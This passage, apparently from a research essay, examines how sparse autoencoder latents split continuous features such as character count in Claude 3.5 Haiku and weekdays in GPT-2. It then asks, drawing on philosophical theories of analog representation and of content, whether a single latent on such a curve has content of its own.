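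A latent on a curve can also look like a compound of its neighbours because it lies between them. On a circle, a decoder direction halfway between two others is proportional to their sum. A latent for mild temperatures might therefore decompose into its neighbours on either side, although mild weather is not a combination of cold and heat. Leask and colleagues found latents in larger dictionaries that closely matched several latents in a smaller one, and they acknowledge that some may be interpolations. Their method does not distinguish interpolations from true compounds.

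"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic units, and that the choice of size is subjective. It recommends trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. This conclusion is about whole dictionaries, and it can't be used to predict how many of the latents added in a larger dictionary will cover a particular curve.

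### Stable ranges for character count

Gurnee and colleagues asked whether the latents for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku were fundamental or just one division among many. Dictionaries of different sizes had latents with very similar receptive fields, including the gradual widening towards higher counts, and the geometry of the decoder directions was fairly consistent. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call the division "in some sense canonical" and take this consistency as a sign that runaway tiling does not occur here. They do not give the dictionary sizes in their discussion, which matters because agreement across a hundredfold range would be much stronger evidence than agreement across a doubling.

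One suggestion is that the start of the line anchors how character counts are divided among latents. Latents spaced around a circle could all shift by the same amount and still cover it equally well, but every character count starts near zero. If the suggestion is right, the division should vary more between dictionaries for closed loops, such as the dates of the year, than for scales with a fixed end.

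An anchor could explain why the pieces start in the same place, but not why they have the same length. A division that starts at the beginning of a line could have ten pieces or twenty, so something else must limit the number. It could be noise, because Haiku's early layers represent the count only to within about 5 characters, and much narrower latents would often respond to the wrong counts. It could also be competition within the dictionary, since one more latent on this curve may lower the loss less than a latent for a new feature. Gurnee and colleagues did not test either explanation.

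Three latents showed a different kind of splitting. All three were active over the same range, from about 20 to 45 characters, but one was active at every line width, another mainly on wide lines, and the third mainly when the line was nearly full. The last two combine the character count with the line width, which Haiku also represents, much as a latent for blue squares combines a colour with a shape. A sparse autoencoder can therefore have more latents without dividing the count more finely.

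### Ten latents in six dimensions

In toy experiments by Michaud and colleagues, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension when features varied in strength. Haiku's count curve lies mostly in six dimensions, so the same ratio would give 12 latents. Gurnee and colleagues found ten, which seems close.

However, both numbers are somewhat flexible. Gurnee and colleagues used six dimensions because six components explained 95% of the variance, and adding or removing a component would change the prediction by two latents. The number of latents depends on how smoothly and strongly a latent must vary with the count to qualify.

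The solutions also look different. If the toy latents formed an opposite pair for each axis, then with six axes a typical token would activate six latents, one from each pair, and each latent would be active across half of the space. In Haiku, only two or three count latents are active at a time, and each covers a limited range. The toy features also had values in every direction from the origin, whereas the count curve covers only a small fraction of the directions in its six dimensions.

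The comparison shows that Haiku's crosscoder uses roughly as many latents as the curve has dimensions, not the thousands that runaway tiling could produce. It does not establish that the same mechanism limits the number in both cases. Spanning six dimensions takes about six latents whatever the mechanism, so a total slightly above six would fit many explanations. A better test would compare curves with different numbers of dimensions and check whether each added dimension brings two more latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, three components are enough for the count curve, so the rule would predict six latents. T-Tech's study of that model cannot test this prediction because T-Tech selected the 20 latents most sensitive to the count.

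### Different designs of autoencoder

The training objective could also make dictionaries of different sizes agree, so their agreement does not show that the borders come from the network. Comparing different designs is more informative. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment with several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, always with 16,384 latents. The table shows three of these designs at similar levels of sparsity.

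| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that autoencoders with the ordinary sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders, so the number of alternative divisions depends partly on the objective. But the most reproducible design is not necessarily the most faithful to the network. In this comparison, it left the most variance unexplained, and an objective that strongly favors certain solutions could produce the same latents in every run even if they represented the network poorly.

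As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed, although many latents still received good labels. The objective alone is therefore not enough to produce stable latents, which depend on structure that GPT-2 acquired during training.

For character count, the widening of the receptive fields also seems to come from the network, because it appears in the probes too, which were trained without sparse reconstruction. We can't use the probes to determine where the borders between latents belong, because the team chose in advance to train one probe for each count.

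The weekday plots by Bhalla and colleagues showed that the shape of the borders between latents also depends on the autoencoder's design. But text about weekdays would rarely produce activations at many of the plotted points. If the days form separate clusters, a border can move a long way through the gap between Monday and Tuesday without changing which latent responds to either. The design can then affect the border without affecting how the autoencoder classifies ordinary text. On a scale without gaps, however, moving a border always moves some values into a different piece.

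Bhalla and colleagues also measured how well different autoencoders matched overall, using optimal transport, which finds the best way to line up two collections and measures the remaining mismatch. The decoder directions matched weakly, and so did the latents' activities on random text, but the match was strong for points on a particular manifold. The researchers conclude that autoencoders preserve the geometry of a manifold even when their individual latents differ.

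Good reconstruction partly guarantees this result. If two autoencoders both reconstruct a curve accurately, the latent activations in each must contain enough information to locate every point on it. The result is still useful because it shows that the designs differ mostly in how they divide the curve, not in the shape they recover.

### One latent for each weekday

Weekdays are a good test of the effect of dictionary size because splitting has a natural stopping point. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post predicted that a small dictionary would have one latent for all the days, a somewhat larger one would have three, enough to span the plane of the circle, and a still larger one would have seven, one for each day. The commenter expected the number to stay at seven after that, at least until other concepts began to mix in.

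Three latents are a plausible intermediate stage because activities cannot be negative, so three is the smallest number of directions that can combine to reach every point in the plane.

*Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, a post from August 2024, reports results for the same GPT-2 autoencoders. The smallest dictionary, with 768 latents, had one latent that responded to all seven days of the week. The largest, with 98,304, had ten day-of-the-week latents, seven that each responded to a single day and three that responded to all seven. This fits the prediction that splitting would reach individual days, though there were ten latents rather than seven.

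The post does not report a stage with three latents. The reader asked about three points in an early plot that looked like such a stage, but one of the researchers replied that they were latents for more than one day. The intermediate step in the prediction is therefore untested.

Although the largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest, the post mentions no latents for parts of a day, such as Tuesday morning. This suggests that splitting slowed or stopped once each day had its own latent. The evidence is limited because the researchers classified each latent by checking only the 20 examples on which it was most active, so a latent classified as Tuesday could still have been weakly active on examples of Monday.

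The idealised circle shows why splitting might stop at seven latents. If they point at seven tight bunches of values, the loss is already as low as it can be. If the values are instead spread evenly around the circle, seven latents have an average total activity of 1.07, and adding more could still reduce the penalty by almost 7%.

Months behaved much like weekdays, but calendar years did not. Most year latents covered ranges or patterns such as the start and end of decades, and only the largest dictionaries had more than a few latents for single years. Years have names too, so splitting could eventually stop at one latent per year. Until then, the calendar gives no reason to prefer a latent for 1963 to 1970 over one for 1965 to 1972.

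Splitting can also stop at places other than named values. Haiku's character count takes whole-number values, so splitting could have continued until a line of 150 characters had 150 latents, one for each count. In the dictionaries that Gurnee and colleagues compared, the latents covered similar ranges, all much wider than a single count. Splitting may therefore stop there because of noise or competition within the dictionary, rather than because of the number of distinct values.

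### Prototypes and borders

A similar problem arises for human concepts, since people also divide continuous qualities such as colour and temperature into categories. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors treats concepts as regions in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. According to Hernández-Conde's *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, one of the theory's central claims is that natural properties correspond to convex regions, meaning regions that contain everything between any two of their points. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* presents convexity as one of several conditions that limit which regions can serve as categories.

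On a temperature scale, a convex category cannot contain very cold and very hot weather with nothing in between. But every interval is convex, so the ranges from 15 to 20 degrees and from 15.3 to 18.9 degrees both qualify. Convexity also depends on the space, since the years covered by one of Llama's last-digit latents are scattered along a timeline but can share a convex region of activation space.

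Gärdenfors uses prototypes, the most typical examples of each category, to explain where the borders lie. Every point belongs to the category with the nearest prototype, and the resulting division is called a Voronoi tessellation. With prototypes at 5, 15 and 25 degrees, the borders fall at 10 and 20. Moving the middle prototype to 17 degrees moves the borders to 11 and 21.

Some autoencoders divide activation space in the same way. If an encoder direction wᵢ has length one, its squared distance from an activation x is

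‖x − wᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² + 1 − 2 x · wᵢ

In a TopK autoencoder without offsets whose encoder directions all have length one, the encoder direction that has the largest dot product with an input is also the nearest to it. Each latent therefore has the highest score in the region where the input is closer to its encoder direction than to any other. These regions form a Voronoi tessellation, with the encoder directions as prototypes. The latents' receptive fields are wider and overlap, because a latent can be active without having the highest score.

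How arbitrary the prototypes' locations are depends on the manifold. Weekday activations form seven clusters, which are obvious places for seven prototypes. For the character count, the start of a line fixes one point but not the spacing of the others. A temperature scale may have no fixed points, unless the network treats values such as the freezing point differently from their neighbours.

Even without obvious prototypes, some divisions are much better than others. Suppose that all temperatures from 0 to 30 degrees are equally common, and that someone who knows only a temperature's category guesses the midpoint of that category. With three categories of 10 degrees each, the mean squared error is 8.3. With widths of 9.5, 10 and 10.5 degrees, it is 8.4, so small changes to the borders hardly matter. With widths of 1, 1 and 28 degrees, it is 61. On a closed loop with evenly spread values,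 every rotation of the best division is equally good.

The choice between two divisions of the curve can be arbitrary even if most possible divisions are much worse than either. An autoencoder's loss ranks divisions by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct the activations, and many may score about equally well. A division that ranks highly summarizes the curve well, but its borders may play no role in the network's computation unless later layers treat the values on either side differently.

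## Analog magnitudes, determinables and determinates

A mercury thermometer and a printed weather report can both represent a temperature of 20 degrees. The mercury rises with the temperature, so a slightly taller column means slightly warmer air. The printed numerals have no such relation to temperature, since "20" is not a bigger mark than "19". Philosophers call representations like the thermometer's analog. The column of mercury is the vehicle, the item that does the representing, and the temperature is the content, what the vehicle represents. If the curve for character count is also analog, a latent that covers counts from 35 to 55 picks out something like a stretch of the thermometer's scale. Whether such a stretch represents anything depends partly on what kind of representation the whole curve is.

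### Three accounts of "analog"

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman explained analog representation in terms of density. In a dense system, there could always be a third mark between any two different marks, representing a number between theirs. Digital representation is instead differentiated, which means that one can in principle tell exactly which mark one has and which number it represents.

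In *Analog and Digital* (1971), David Lewis objected that some analog devices are not dense. An analog computer can receive the number 137 as a resistance of 137 ohms. The operator might set this resistance by sliding a contact along a wire, or by turning a switch that connects a whole number of 1-ohm resistors. The switch has no setting between 137 and 138, but the computer is analog either way. Lewis also described a device that multiplies x by y. Fluid drains from one vessel in a time proportional to x, and during that time more fluid flows into another vessel at a rate proportional to y, so the amount collected gives the product. The device would still be analog if the fluid consisted of 1-gram pellets.

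Lewis proposed that analog representation is representation by physical magnitudes that are "primitive or almost primitive". A good formulation of physics would treat these magnitudes as basic, like voltage, or could define them very simply, like resistance rounded to the nearest ohm. Without this restriction, digital computers would count as analog, because one can define a magnitude from the signs of 36 voltages that equals the binary number they encode. That definition takes a lot of arithmetic, so the restriction excludes it. In Lewis's account, digital representation uses the many combinations of a few elements, each with only a few possible values.

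Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, relies less on physics and more on how vehicle and content vary together. Some property P of the vehicle must specify the quantity Q, and P must be a monotonic function of Q, which means that it never changes direction as Q increases. The definition also includes a resolution r. If P rises with Q, then

if P₂ − P₁ ≥ r, then Q₂ > Q₁

A difference in P smaller than r does not represent any difference in Q. The second hand of a ticking clock therefore counts as analog, with a resolution of one tick. Its angle increases with time in steps rather than continuously, and its slight wobble after each tick does not represent any difference in time.

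### Which magnitude does the representing?

A representation can be analog at one level and digital at the level below, so a curve in activation space could be analog even though computer chips store activations as binary digits. The relevant magnitudes are then the numbers that the network computes with. A strict reading of Lewis's definition would instead make everything in a language model digital, because of how chips store it. Maley points out the reverse case in digital computers, where each digit is a small analog representation because a higher voltage represents 1 and a lower one represents 0.

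Goodman's account fits the character-count curve only in part. If we treat activations as exact real numbers, there is always another position between any two on the curve, but the curve represents whole numbers of characters, and there are none between 42 and 43. *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception* (Beck 2023) identifies a related practical conception, on which nobody can read or copy an analog representation with perfect precision. Haiku's count meets this condition, since probes read it with an error of about 5 characters. But a badly smudged numeral can also be hard to read, so meeting the condition doesn't show that a representation is analog.

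Lewis and Maley require a magnitude that varies with the count. Gurnee and colleagues describe the count in terms of angular movement along the curve, and they treat the length of the activation's projection onto the subspace as the model's confidence, which rules out length as the magnitude. Angle is an obvious choice on a plain circle around the origin, but on a rippled curve "angle" can mean two things.

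On the idealised curve made of a constant and two cosine frequencies of equal weight, one number θ, the phase, determines every coordinate and runs from 0 to 360 degrees around the loop. The angle between a point's vector and the vector at θ = 0 is 78 degrees at θ = 60, rises to about 104 degrees, and is back at 78 degrees at θ = 180. A mechanism that measured only this angle could not tell these two distant positions apart. The phase distinguishes them, and so does arc length, the distance travelled along the curve, because for vectors of length one it is √2 θ, with θ in radians.

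Haiku's real curve is less regular, so phase and arc length may not be proportional. Both can still increase whenever the count does, which is all Maley's definition of analog representation requires. The output of the simple linear probe also increases with the count, apart from small errors. Covariation alone therefore does not determine which of the three magnitudes is the vehicle.

Maley's account of analog computation adds the condition that the mechanism must respond to the property that does the representing. No part of Haiku is known to trace the curve and measure its length. The boundary heads apply linear maps and take dot products, and on the idealised curve their scores depend on the difference between two phases. Phase is therefore the best candidate for the representing property when these heads use the count. Katz, in *Analog representations and their users*, goes further,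 arguing that only a scheme of representation together with its user can be classed as analog or not. If so, one curve could be an analog representation for the boundary heads but not for another part of the network.

A single count latent is not an analog representation of the count in Maley's sense, because its activity rises and then falls as the line gets longer. At best, its activity represents how close the count is to the middle of the latent's range. The ten latents together do not form a digital code either, because only two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time and their exact levels of activity matter.

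### Weber's law

Cognitive scientists use the term "analog magnitude representation" for the way humans and other animals seem to represent quantities such as length, duration and number. Its behavioural mark is Weber's law. The smallest difference ΔS that a subject can reliably detect is proportional to the size S of the stimulus:

ΔS / S = k

For example, people distinguish lines of 4 and 5 inches just as easily as lines of 40 and 50 inches, because the ratio is the same.

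Beck argues that analog vehicles are the best explanation of this pattern. Suppose that a neuron's firing rate represents length, and that noise makes the rate vary a little. A line of 40 inches will then often produce the same rate as one of 39 inches, and almost never the same rate as one of 20. If the brain instead used binary digits, and noise flipped them at random, nearby lengths would not be the easiest to confuse. One flip can turn 40 (101000) into 32 (100000), but turning it into 39 (100111) takes four. Beck acknowledges that a suitable pattern of noise could make a digital code obey Weber's law too, but considers such a pattern ad hoc. An analog code also needs the right noise to obey the law. The noise must grow with length if firing rate is proportional to length, and must be constant if firing rate follows the logarithm of length.

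In Haiku, the latents for higher character counts have wider receptive fields, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues compare to biological number perception. Weber's law would require the widths to grow in proportion to the count. The two latents active on the word "called" cover roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, so both ranges are about 20 wide. Proportional growth would make the second about 24 wide. These endpoints are too approximate to refute the law, but they do not support it either.

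Haiku's way of counting also suggests that its uncertainty grows more slowly than Weber's law predicts. If each token's length adds an independent error, the errors partly cancel, and the uncertainty grows with the square root of the count. It would then be twice as large at 120 characters as at 30, rather than four times as large. Weber's law also describes how well a subject can tell two magnitudes apart, which can't be read off the receptive field of a single detector, because several broad, overlapping detectors can together locate a count more precisely than any one of them.

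The analogy with a firing rate doesn't extend to the vehicle. A neuron can represent a longer line by firing faster, but Haiku represents a longer line of text by changing the direction of its activation, without necessarily making the activation larger.

Numbers written in text are a closer match to the human case. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B sentences containing 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the later half of the layers, distances between activations matched differences between the numbers' logarithms better than differences between the numbers themselves. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic differences explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances, while the plain differences explained 14% to 32%. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200, and this spacing produces Weber's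 law if the noise is constant.

The models' behaviour did not always match this geometry. To choose the larger of two quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama needed a difference of about 20%, which is within the human range, but Mistral showed no comparable threshold. Both performed at chance when comparing durations or distances, although they also represented these logarithmically. In early layers, shifting activations along the direction for number had about four times as much effect on the answers as shifting them in random directions. In later layers, where the logarithmic geometry was clearest, it had hardly more effect than a random shift.

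Cacioli attributes the spacing to the training text, in which small numbers are much more common. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a number n fell roughly as n^−0.77. A system with limited capacity does best when it represents common values more precisely. Something similar could happen with character counts, because every line passes through the low counts and only long lines reach the high ones. The widening in Haiku could then come from the frequency of the counts, from accumulated counting errors, or from both.

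### Whole numbers, cycles and dates

Character counts are whole numbers, which is a problem only for accounts of analog representation that require density. Lewis's switch and Maley's ticking clock also have separate steps. Psychologists apply the idea to number too. Clarke and Beck, in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, argue that the approximate number system, which people and animals use to estimate how many things they perceive, represents rational numbers, which include whole numbers.

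Weekdays are harder to classify. Beck adopts Christopher Peacocke's description of extensive magnitudes, according to which there is a fact about how many times greater one value is than another. A line of 40 characters is twice as long as one of 20, but Friday isn't greater than Tuesday at all, because the days have a cyclic order and no natural first member. We could number the days from 1 to 7 starting with Monday, but the number would then drop from 7 to 1 between Sunday and Monday. The second hand of a clock also moves in a circle, but it avoids this problem if we take it to represent the seconds elapsed since the last full minute, which have a natural zero.

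Weekdays are therefore not magnitudes in the strict sense, and a circle of weekdays is not an analog magnitude representation. The circle still preserves some structure, because moving forward three days is always three-sevenths of a turn. Philosophers call vehicles "structural representations" when their internal relations match relations among the things represented, as in a map. Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, considers whether structural and analog representation are the same kind. If they are, the weekday circle is analog in a broader sense that doesn't require "more" and "less".

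A network can turn a cycle into a magnitude. To find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B converts August to 8 and adds 6. The sum, 14, is greater than 8, whereas February is not greater than August. Surprisingly, Llama represents the sum with circles that have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Lewis's example of a digital device with rotating parts is the odometer, whose wheels each show one of ten digits, and Llama's circle with period 10 similarly gives the last digit of the sum. The other periods do not correspond to decimal places, but the sum still seems closer to a digital representation than Haiku's count is. A circular shape in activation space is therefore not enough to make a representation analog.

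Calendar years have a linear order but no meaningful ratios, since the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000 in any useful sense. The time elapsed since a year does have meaningful ratios. In GPT-2, the distances between the representations of years matched the logarithms of the years' distances from 2019. GPT-2's curve may therefore represent how long ago a year was, which is a magnitude.

### Determinables and determinates

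Even if the whole curve is an analog representation of the count, its stretches may not have content. The stretch from 35 to 55 corresponds to a property more specific than having some character count and less specific than having a count of 42. Philosophers call the general property a determinable and the more specific ways of having it determinates, modern terminology that W. E. Johnson introduced in 1921. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, the labels are usually relative. Red, for example, is a determinate of colour but a determinable in relation to scarlet. An encyclopedia.com article, also called *Determinables and Determinates*, includes number and age among its examples.

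A determinate is a more specific way of having a property, as scarlet is a more specific way of being red. A species instead adds a separate property to its genus, as human being adds rationality to animal in the traditional example. Feature splitting can follow either pattern. A latent for temperatures from 15 to 20 degrees makes temperature more specific. The Haiku latent that is active at counts of about 20 to 45, mainly on wide lines, narrows the count but also adds a second property, line width.

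The vehicle has a matching hierarchy. An activation somewhere on the count curve corresponds to having some character count, one within a certain stretch of the curve to a count from 35 to 55, and one at a particular point to a count of 42. Because the curve preserves the order of the counts, every stretch of it corresponds to an unbroken range.

The latents' ranges fit less well into a hierarchy of determinates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinates vs. Determinables*, Johnson held that determinates of the same determinable exclude one another, so no surface can be entirely red and entirely blue. Red and scarlet are compatible because one is a more specific form of the other. But a count of 50 falls within both 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and neither range contains the other, so these ranges are not mutually exclusive determinates in Johnson's sense. Assigning each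 count only to its most active latent would make the ranges exclusive, but it would discard the graded overlap that makes the reconstruction accurate.

### Represented or only definable

A piece cut from a photograph of a cat can be a photograph of the cat's ears, but a stretch of the curve does not necessarily have its own content in this way. Maley, in *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*, shows that parts of an analog representation do not always represent parts of what the whole represents. For them to do so, both the vehicle and the content must have parts. Lengths have parts, but a temperature of 20 degrees does not contain temperatures of 15 and 5. So if a column of 70 millimetres represents 70 degrees, its lowest 10 millimetres do not represent a part of that temperature.

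Character counts have parts, since a line of 42 characters contains its first 35. But the activation at a token occupies a single point on the curve, which consists of all the points it could occupy. A stretch of the curve is a range of possible vehicles, like a range of marks on a thermometer, not a part of any one vehicle. Clarke argues that analogue mental representations have privileged constituents, using the approximate number system as the main example. To apply this to Haiku, one would have to show that the network's count has such constituents and that the latents match them.

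On a different proposal, by John Kulvicki and discussed by Maley, we can describe a thermometer's vehicle less specifically, as a column between 70 and 80 millimetres high. So described, it represents a temperature between 70 and 80 degrees. Likewise, an activation on the stretch from 35 to 55 would represent a count from 35 to 55, and the latent's range would be a content of the representation, although a less specific one.

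The objection to Kulvicki's proposal is that it works for every interval. Counts from 1 to 150 form 11,325 intervals, including those with a single member, and we can define a stretch of the curve for each. If Haiku represents all of them, it represents 35 to 55 in no stronger sense than 36 to 54. A latent that covers 35 to 55 would have content, but so would a range chosen at random. The proposal therefore gives the latent's borders no special status.

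One reply is that only some intervals matter to what the system does. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees responds differently to 17 and 19 degrees, but in the same way to 19 and 21. Countless intervals could be defined over its thermometer's readings, but the heating depends only on whether the temperature is below 18. On this view, a representation's content depends on how other parts of the system use it.

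By this standard, the line-breaking task gives little support to fixed ranges. The word "aluminum", with its space and full stop, takes up 10 characters, so it fits on a 50-character line only if the count so far is at most 40. The word "tin" takes up 5 and fits up to a count of 45. On an 80-character line, the limits are 70 and 75. The cutoff therefore depends on the next word and the line width, but a latent that is always active from 35 to 55 has the same range in every case.

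Noise also makes some intervals better candidates for content than others, since an imprecise representation cannot distinguish values that are too close together. Beck suggests that the content of a perception may be a set of possibilities. Seeing 7 strokes might represent that there are between 5 and 9, and seeing 27 that there are perhaps between 20 and 34. Haiku's activation at a count of 42 might similarly represent a range around 42. This range is a real content of intermediate generality, but its endpoints shift with every character, so it doesn't match the fixed range of any latent.

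Lewis's account of digital elements shows when fixed borders cause less trouble. On this account, an element that changes in steps is differentiated if the underlying magnitude never takes values at or near the points where it steps. Weekday activations nearly meet this condition because there are gaps between their clusters, but ordinary lines of text pass through counts on both sides of every border.

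A border on a continuous scale could still have a special role in a network. People see a rainbow as bands, and they distinguish two wavelengths on either side of the border between red and orange more easily than two wavelengths equally far apart within the red. Beck describes this categorical perception as having digital content, because discrimination changes suddenly at the border. One could look for the same pattern in Haiku by changing the count from 33 to 37 and then from 43 to 47, after adjusting for the curve's spacing. If later layers responded no more strongly to the first change than to the second, the latent's border at 35 would have no special role in the network.

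## Whether a single latent has content of its own

A thermostat's cutoff at 18 degrees matters because the heating depends on it. Several philosophers have based general theories of content on this link between content and use. Their theories support a direct argument against the view that a latent on a curve has its own content. In this argument, a consumer is any later part of a network that takes a representation as input and uses it, as the boundary heads in Haiku do.

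1. An item in a network has its own content only if some consumer uses it as a distinct item.
2. Later layers read the activation's position on the curve.
3. Later layers do not respond in a special way to the borders between latents.
4. So a latent on the curve has no content of its own. It only marks off part of one representation.

The conclusion that a single latent has no content of its own requires both that later layers read position on the manifold and that they do not respond to the range a single latent covers. The first claim does not imply the second, since someone can read a thermometer to the nearest degree and also put on a coat whenever it shows less than 10. A defender of latents can deny that content requires use, argue that later layers do read latents, or look for a later component whose behavior changes at the edge of the range where a latent is active.

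### Indication without use

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske explained information without mentioning a consumer. On his account, a signal carries the information that something is so if, given the signal and the normal background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. If a latent is active only on lines of 35 to 55 characters, its activity carries the information that the character count is in that range, whether or not any part of Haiku responds to it. The borders are only approximate, so the range may have to be wider for the probability to be 1, but some range will meet that condition.

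The same activity also carries the information that the count is between 30 and 60, and that it is below 100. Dretske dealt with this by calling the most specific information a signal carries about something digital, and the less specific information it includes analog. (Lewis and Maley use the words differently.) If we know only that the latent is active, the range is the most specific thing we can learn about the count. But Haiku's activation gives the count to within a few characters, so the range is just one of many less specific things it carries. According to Dretske, a system forms a concept when it extracts one piece of information and discards the extra detail. The autoencoder discards the detail by comparing a score with a threshold. Researchers know of nothing in Haiku that does the same.

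Information of this kind is too easy to find. A probe with suitable thresholds would respond to counts from 36 to 54 and carry information about that range just as reliably. It also leaves no room for the latent to be wrong about the count. If the latent sometimes became active at 60 characters, we would have to conclude that it had indicated a wider range all along.

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) allows for error by requiring that an item have the function of indicating something. An item can acquire this function when a learning process gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates, so this theory too makes content depend on use. The autoencoder's training gave the latent its range, and the latent's function there is to help rebuild activations. The range would have a function in Haiku only if Haiku's own training had given it a role.

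### Content from use

In *Biosemantics* (1989), Ruth Millikan argues that the content of a representation is the condition that must hold for its consumers, the systems that use it, to do their job in the normal way. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so on her account the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms.

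For a language model, training can take the place of natural selection, because it kept the weights that improved the model's predictions. A boundary head improves them when the count it reads is close to the real one. Suppose the activation is at the position for 36 characters, but the line has 42. On a 50-character line, Haiku would act as if "aluminum" still fitted, and the line would overflow. The head can fail in this way even though both counts are within the latent's range of 35 to 55, so that range is not the condition its success depends on.

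Millikan's theory also explains why Haiku's response to the inserted "@@" was an error. The count was not what the later layers needed.

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), looks for the relation between internal states and the world that explains how a system performs its task. The relation between position on the manifold and character count explains how Haiku breaks lines correctly at many widths and before words of many lengths. A single latent explains much less. The pair of latents that led Gurnee and colleagues to the boundary heads explains roughly why a head responded near the end of a 50-character line. To explain why the head responds differently at two counts within one latent's range, such as 37 and 48, we also need to know how active each latent is, which amounts to describing the position again.

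Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns similar ideas into tests for language models. For part of a model to represent a property, its activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Haiku's curve meets all three conditions. Probes can read the count from the curve, removing its subspace makes Haiku worse at predicting line breaks, and replacing one count with another makes Haiku break lines in the wrong places.

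A count latent easily passes the test for information. Removing it would probably also disturb the line breaks, but so would removing many other directions that cross the same stretch of the curve. The test for misrepresentation is harder to pass, because we would have to make Haiku act as if the count were between 35 and 55 without making it act as if the count were any particular number. Every point on the curve represents a particular count, so moving the activation into the latent's range also selects a count within that range.

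Haiku could still represent ranges in another way. On a plain circle of radius 1, the average of all the points on an arc points towards the middle of the arc but is shorter than the radius. If the arc extends by an angle a on either side of its middle, the length of the average is

sin(a)/a

with a in radians. This is 0.90 for a quarter of the circle and 0.64 for half of it. If length reflects Haiku's confidence in the count, a shorter vector could mean that the count lies somewhere in a wider range. But such a range could have its middle at any count. It would give no special status to the ten ranges in the dictionary.

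### Content from a place in a structure

A dot on a map represents a particular town because of where it lies relative to the other dots, and alone on a blank sheet it would represent nothing. Shea accepts this kind of content too, provided that the system's processing is sensitive to those relations and they matter to its task.

The count curve meets both conditions. A boundary head compares a count of 42 with a width of 50 much as it compares 62 with 70, because it rotates one whole curve against the other. The head therefore uses distance along the curve, which corresponds to a number of characters. The point for 42 represents 42 partly because it lies just past the point for 41 and eight characters short of the point for 50.

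A structural theory gives latents a better claim to content than the argument against them suggests. The ten decoder directions also have an order, and neighbouring ones are similar, so the latent for 35 to 55 characters has a place between two others. It could represent its stretch of the curve as a district on a map represents part of a country. But this content depends on the other nine latents, because a single direction has no order by itself. And if we moved every border by five characters, the new family would match the order of the counts just as well. Bhalla and colleagues also conclude that geometric meaning belongs to the whole group of latents that tile a manifold.

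### Where a network can have borders

A latent combines a direction with a threshold, and only the threshold gives it a border. Moving an activation by a given amount in a given direction changes a linear map's output by the same amount wherever the activation started. A latent's border can therefore affect the network only at a nonlinear step, such as a neuron's threshold, the choice of a token, or the softmax that turns an attention head's scores into attention weights.

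In Haiku, the softmax makes a boundary head's attention to the earlier line break rise quickly near the margin, but the margin comes at different counts on different lines, so a latent with a fixed range cannot match it.

Near the end of the network, Gurnee and colleagues found latents whose borders do match changes in behaviour. "Break predictors" are active only if the next word is too long for the remaining space, so their borders separate cases that Haiku has to treat differently. In the aluminum passage, one of them influenced the prediction more than any other latent did, raising the probability of a line break and lowering that of "aluminum". "Break suppressors" are active when the next word only just fits, and they make a break less likely.

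The argument therefore does not apply to all latents. It could also fail to apply to a count latent if some consumer switched at the latent's border. These borders play no role in line breaking as researchers currently understand it, which is good evidence that no consumer switches there, but does not rule out that one of Haiku's later neurons does.

### Whether a true redescription creates a vehicle

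A defender of latents might accept the account of rotations and still say that the boundary heads read latents. Because the two descriptions are dual, we can write a head's score as a sum with one term for each active pair of latents. "The head compares two positions" and "the head combines several latents" would then both be true descriptions of the same computation.

A description in terms of latents can be true without the latents being vehicles of content. A boat's velocity can be split exactly into northward and eastward parts, or into north-eastward and north-westward parts. If an engine is pushing the boat north while a current carries it east, only the first pair corresponds to separate causes. We need to know about the engine and the current to tell this, because we can't infer it from the velocity alone.

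In Haiku, the separate causes are attention heads. The five main heads in the first layer write along rays that cannot match the ten decoder directions one-to-one. The latents also do not vary independently in ordinary text, because the count determines how active each of the ten is, apart from noise and influences such as line width.

But requiring latents to vary independently is too strict. The distance a car has travelled determines every digit on its odometer, and each digit still has its own content. However, each digit also has its own wheel, which turns the next one, and a driver can read the tens without looking at the units. To show that latents have their own content in the same way, one would have to find the mechanism that treats them separately.

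The defender could also say that latents are real at a higher level of description, as temperature is real even though physicists can describe a gas molecule by molecule. Temperature deserves this status because simple laws connect it to pressure and volume, whatever the individual molecules are doing. For the character count, however, the curve is a simpler description than the latents. Gurnee and colleagues point out that finding a curve takes a lot of work and may be impractical for concepts whose values nobody knows how to arrange. Latents may then be the only available description, which is a good reason for researchers to use them but not evidence that the network uses them.

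### Place cells and curve detectors

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count latents to place cells, and the latents for remaining space to boundary cells. A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in one region of its surroundings. Many such cells, with overlapping regions, cover the whole space. Boundary cells fire at particular distances from a wall.

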